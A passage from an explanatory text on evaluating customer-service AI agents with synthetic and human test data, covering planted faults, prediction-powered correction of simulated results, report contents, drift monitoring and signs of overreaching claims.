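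The shop plants timeouts, lost replies and incomplete orders like those in its logs. Each case has a copy without the fault, so any difference between the two results comes from the fault or from the agent's variation between runs. Suppose an agent issues a second refund in one of every 20 cases where the reply to a successful refund is lost. With 100 such cases, the shop is almost certain to see the error at least once.

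The shop should weight the agent's success rates by how often faults occur in real conversations, rather than average the parts of the test set. If the agent succeeds on 78% of the requests without a fault and 60% of those with one, pooling the 600 runs would give 72%. But faults disturb only 4% of conversations, so the weighted rate is 77.3%. This figure excludes the synthetic and replayed cases. The replayed conversations stop just before the old agent submitted or refused a return, so the shop can use them to test whether a new version makes that decision better.

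The live returns are there to check whether the copy of the shop is realistic. With 100 live returns, the difference between the live success rate and the copy's has a margin of error of about nine points, so the comparison can reveal only a large discrepancy. If one appears, the shop should find its cause before relying on the other parts.

All 1,000 traces go through the structural audit described earlier. It checks that arguments are valid and grounded, records are complete, confirmation comes before the return, the payment method is permitted and no item is refunded twice. In a replayed conversation, the audit checks the recorded steps and the new step separately, so that the old agent's mistakes don't count against the new one. Each trace also records its source, the versions of the replacement program and the agent, and any planted change. Without these details, nobody could later separate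 the parts of the test set or remove a conversation if a customer withdrew consent.

Before using the set to test a monitor, the shop can copy Mahoney and Chan's one-byte experiment. A simple program tries to tell the 200 runs with faults from their 200 twins using a single irrelevant field, such as the format of the order number or the time of day. By chance it should get about 200 of the 400 right, and rarely more than 220. A score of 300 would mean that planting the faults had also changed that field, and that a monitor could pass the test by reading the field instead of detecting the faults. If the program tries enough fields, one will look predictive by luck, so it should choose the field on half of the pairs and confirm the result on the other half.

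## Correcting and reporting the result

Conversations with people cost far more than simulated ones, so an evaluator usually has many simulated results and few human ones. Prediction-powered inference uses the human results to correct the simulated ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have machine predictions for many cases and real measurements for a few, as when a program classifies thousands of galaxies and astronomers check some of them. In an agent test, the result with a simulated user is the prediction and the result with a person is the measurement.

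### Adding the average difference

The evaluator runs *N* tasks with simulated users only, and *n* further tasks both with a simulated user and with a person. Let *f* be 1 if the agent succeeds on a task with the simulated user and 0 if it fails, and let *Y* be the same for the person. Then

estimate = mean of *f* over the *N* tasks + mean of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* tasks.

The second term, called the rectifier, is the average error of the simulation with its sign reversed. The standard error is

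√(Var(*Y* − *f*) / *n* + Var(*f*) / *N*).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 further tasks run both ways, it succeeds 77 times with simulated users and 64 times with people, a gap almost as wide as the largest in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The rectifier is −13 points, so the estimate is 78 − 13 = 65%. It would be 65% however the 77 and the 64 successes overlapped, but its precision depends on the overlap:

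| 100 tasks run both ways | Scattered errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success both ways | 58 | 64 |
| Success only in simulation | 19 | 13 |
| Success only with people | 6 | 0 |
| Failure both ways | 17 | 23 |
| Standard error, human runs alone | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Standard error, corrected simulation | 0.050 | 0.036 |

Simulation reduces the number of human runs needed only when simulated and human outcomes agree task by task. With scattered errors, the variance of the difference is 0.25 − 0.13² = 0.233, slightly more than the variance of the human results (0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230), so the thousand simulated tasks add no precision. With one-sided errors, the variance of the difference is only 0.113, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 177 human runs.

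A low calibration error doesn't guarantee such agreement, because it compares success rates within groups of tasks. If the agent succeeds on half of a group's tasks with people and on half in simulation, the group contributes no error, even if the two halves have no task in common.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce the risk of ending up worse off by giving the simulated results a weight λ:

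estimate = mean of *Y* + λ × (mean of *f* over the *N* tasks − mean of *f* over the *n* tasks).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The weight that gives the most precise estimate is Cov(*Y*, *f*) / (Var(*f*) × (1 + *n*/*N*)), which the evaluator can estimate from the paired tasks. For the scattered errors it is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 64.4% with a standard error of 0.044. Reaching the same precision with human runs alone would take about 120 of them, so the simulation has replaced about 20 human runs. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts how much it relies on automatic results as evidence about their accuracy comes in.

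Running more simulated tasks would barely reduce the standard errors. With a million tasks, the original method's standard errors would still be 0.048 and 0.034, because the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

Repeating each simulated task helps more. For the agent in the earlier variance example, the correlation between one simulated and one human run of the same task would be only 0.57, even if the simulator imitated customers perfectly. Averaging five simulated runs of every task would raise it to 0.70. With ten simulated tasks for each human one and the best weight, 100 human runs would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 182 human runs alone, compared with 142 when each task is simulated once.

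### Evidence from robot tests

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm that picks up objects. They tested 60 objects both on the real arm and in simulation, then up to 700 more in simulation only. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.72, and the 90% interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. The researchers calculate that they needed over 25% fewer real trials than they would have needed to get the same precision without simulation. With a different control model, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

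Without that model's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The model did well from the other positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. An agent that succeeds with nearly every customer may pose the same problem.

One reservation about these savings is that the additional simulated objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real one. If those objects were easier or harder to pick up, the correction would not have removed the difference.

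### When a correction doesn't carry over

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) warns that the intervals may be invalid if the evaluator doesn't choose the paired cases at random, or if those cases don't represent production. Suppose a shop uses 100 real requests for the pairs but invents the other 1,000, and the agent succeeds on 87% of the invented requests because they are easier. The original method gives 87 − 13 = 74%, but the human success rate on real requests was 64%. *PERRY* (2025) points out that the method assumes a large set of existing observations, with the model supplying only the labels. The shop should therefore draw all 1,100 requests from its logs and pick the 100 at random. If it invents all 1,100, the correction still works, but the result describes people attempting invented tasks.

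A single correction can also be wrong for individual conditions, as Seshadri and colleagues found when simulation erred in opposite directions on hard and moderate tasks. Suppose the 100 pairs divide as follows:

| Requests | Pairs | Success in simulation | Success with people | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70 | 56 (80%) | 53 (76%) | −4 points |
| Unclear | 30 | 21 (70%) | 11 (37%) | −33 points |

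If half of all requests were unclear, the simulated rate would be 75%, and subtracting 13 points would give 62%. Correcting each condition separately gives 56%, but with a wider margin of error, because 30 human runs are only enough to estimate the rate for unclear requests to within about 17 points.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that skipping human runs because a simulator has matched people before is a heuristic approach, unsuitable for confirming a claim. They cite an attempt to repeat 156 published experiments with simulated participants. Someone who checked only the known effects would have trusted the models, which reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

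Borrowing a correction from a similar group is better than making none. Zerhoudi (*Wrong Together*, 2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries. He measured the models' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The mean error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, so two thirds of it remained. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the mean error to 0.246. By analogy, a shop that has a correction for returns might try it on exchanges, but would have little reason to use it for lost parcels.

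Bias can also cancel, though perhaps only partly, when the evaluator compares two versions of an agent. In Zerhoudi's data, the mean error was 0.199 for a single country and 0.166 for the difference between two countries. A simulator that answers every question willingly may make a version that asks many questions look better than it is, so people should try both versions on some tasks. The evaluator can then correct the difference between the versions the same way as a success rate.

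### What a sound report contains

Suppose the shop carried out the paired test on real requests and found the scattered errors. Its report might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent 2.3, with the versions of its model, prompt, tools and returns policy |
| Source of each trace | 1,100 return requests sampled from the March–May logs, with personal details replaced; simulated users for all, paid participants for 100 chosen at random |
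| Conditions covered | Clear and unclear requests in English, with working tools |
| Conditions absent | Tool faults (4% of conversations in the logs), changed goals (frequency unknown), hostile messages, other languages |
| Frequencies assumed | 70% clear and 30% unclear, as in the logs |
| Repeats | One run per task with each kind of user |
| Results by condition, with people | Clear 76% (53 of 70), unclear 37% (11 of 30) |
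| Overall result | 64%, 95% interval 56% to 73%, corrected with a weight of 0.45 |
| Claim supported | With working tools, agent 2.3 completes between 56% and 73% of English-language returns like those of March to May, when participants play the customers |

If a report lists each missing condition and how often it occurs, readers can calculate how much that condition could change the total, as with the earlier bounds. The claim includes the participants because they were acting out other people's requests.

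Published guidance covers most of these items, but no single document is enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that every agent evaluation report the model and its settings, the harness, the environment, four separate kinds of outcome, the repeated runs with their costs and failures, and the archived traces. The four outcomes are attempted, technically completed, compliant with policy, and externally verified. For a refund, these might mean that the agent called the tool, the database changed, the customer had agreed, and the money arrived.

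*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds exact versions of the task set, measures of spread instead of single scores, and the boundary conditions tested. Neither list includes where the tasks came from or how often each condition occurs in use, the two things a reader most needs to know when the data is synthetic.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a checklist for the test itself. Applying it to ten benchmarks revealed faults that misstated performance by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, according to the abstract, τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. Human runs can't correct a fault like this, because the same scorer grades them.

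In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), two systems failed on the same 28 prompts, but the records could not show whether the cause was difficult tasks, missing prerequisites or weaknesses the models shared. The paper recommends giving each run an identifier that links its prompt, output, trace, score and system configuration.

Most official and general-purpose standards cover agents only partly or not at all. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes agent evaluations, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to NIST's draft guidance and to a protocol from METR. *STREAM (ChemBio)* begins with chemical and biological tests. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a five-part questionnaire and demonstrates it on tests of image recognition, code writing and chat, none of which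 involves an agent working in a changing environment. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format for general-purpose models. A shop can use any of these as a template and add the missing entries.

### Detecting a change in use

The result covers March to May. By autumn, customers may ask for different things, the provider may have updated the model, or the shop may have changed its policy. The Australian Government's addendum to its AI technical standard calls continuous evaluation essential for agents. Two regular measurements would cover most of what the shop needs.

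One is the mix of requests. Each month, an employee sorts a random sample of conversations into the report's conditions. Suppose 78 of 200 are unclear, or 39% instead of 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect on the overall success rate is

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (new share − old share) × *s*(*c*) = −0.09 × 76% + 0.09 × 37% = −3.5 points.

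The shop can make this adjustment without running a test. The further apart the success rates are, the more a change in the mix matters. If the rates are similar, even a large change may barely matter. The shop has no success rate for conversations that fit none of the conditions, so it needs to count them separately.

The other measurement is whether the agent still succeeds. Running the fixed test set every week and having people review a random sample of live conversations helps to locate a problem:

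| Fixed set | Live sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model, the prompt or a tool has changed |
| Steady | Falls | Customers or their requests have changed, or the live systems no longer match the test copy |
| Falls | Steady | The test is out of date, for example because its answers assume an old return window |

Live review is slow to detect small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 64% to 54%, the shop must review nearly 400 conversations from each period. In the meantime, it can watch figures it records for every conversation, such as transfers to an employee or second contacts about the same order. These don't measure success directly, but reviewers can use a sudden jump to decide where to look.

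Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the shop tests for a change every week at the usual 5% significance level, it will get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A threshold of three standard errors reduces this to about one every seven years, but real changes will take longer to detect.

### When to refresh the set

A calendar alone is a poor guide, since a set can become outdated in a day or remain useful for years. These events call for different repairs:

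- When a business rule changes, correct the affected reference answers before the next run.
- When the mix changes, adjust the weights. Add cases only where a condition that has become common has too few for a usable margin.
- When a new kind of request appears, compare its share with the uncertainty the shop can accept. A kind that makes up 2% of requests can move the total by up to two points.
- When the agent or the simulator changes, repeat a sample of tasks with people and recalculate the correction.
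- When developers have tuned the agent on the cases, or the cases have become public, keep them for regression tests and draw new ones for estimating success.

Refreshing the set conflicts with comparing results over time, and the checklist on the UIUC Kang Lab's website requires a setup that does not change. The shop can do both by giving each edition of the set a version number and running the same agent on the old and new editions. If the agent scores 80% on the old edition and 74% on the new one, the new edition is about six points harder for that agent. Without this comparison, the shop could blame the agent for a drop in score that the harder test caused.

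### Signs that a result overreaches

NIST's *New Report*, which announces its publication on statistical models for evaluation, lists three common faults in reporting: implicit assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance, and poorly quantified uncertainty. In reports on agents tested with synthetic data, a reader can look for these signs:

- The claim mentions customers, but only simulated users took part. Such a test shows that the agent can handle that simulator's way of giving information and reacting to mistakes.
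- The margin of error covers only the simulated runs. In the worked example, 1,000 simulated tasks give 78% with a margin of about 2.5 points, an interval that lies far above the 64% measured with people.
- The evaluator offers agreement among several simulators as proof of accuracy. In Zerhoudi's study, 58% of the error variance was common to all six models. He set aside the fifth of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Of the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8% were still off by more than ten percentage points.
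- The report gives one overall percentage without the share of each condition. A reader with a different mix of customers can't use it.
- The abstract is broader than the table of conditions. "Robust to tool failures" may mean that the agent survived timeouts at a single fault rate.
- The evaluator tried several prompts and reports the best score from the same cases. If ten equally good prompts each run once on 100 tasks, with the variances used earlier, the best will score four or five points above its true rate on those tasks by luck alone. A fresh set of cases removes this advantage.
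- Runs are missing from the denominator. The report needs both the number excluded and the result with them included.
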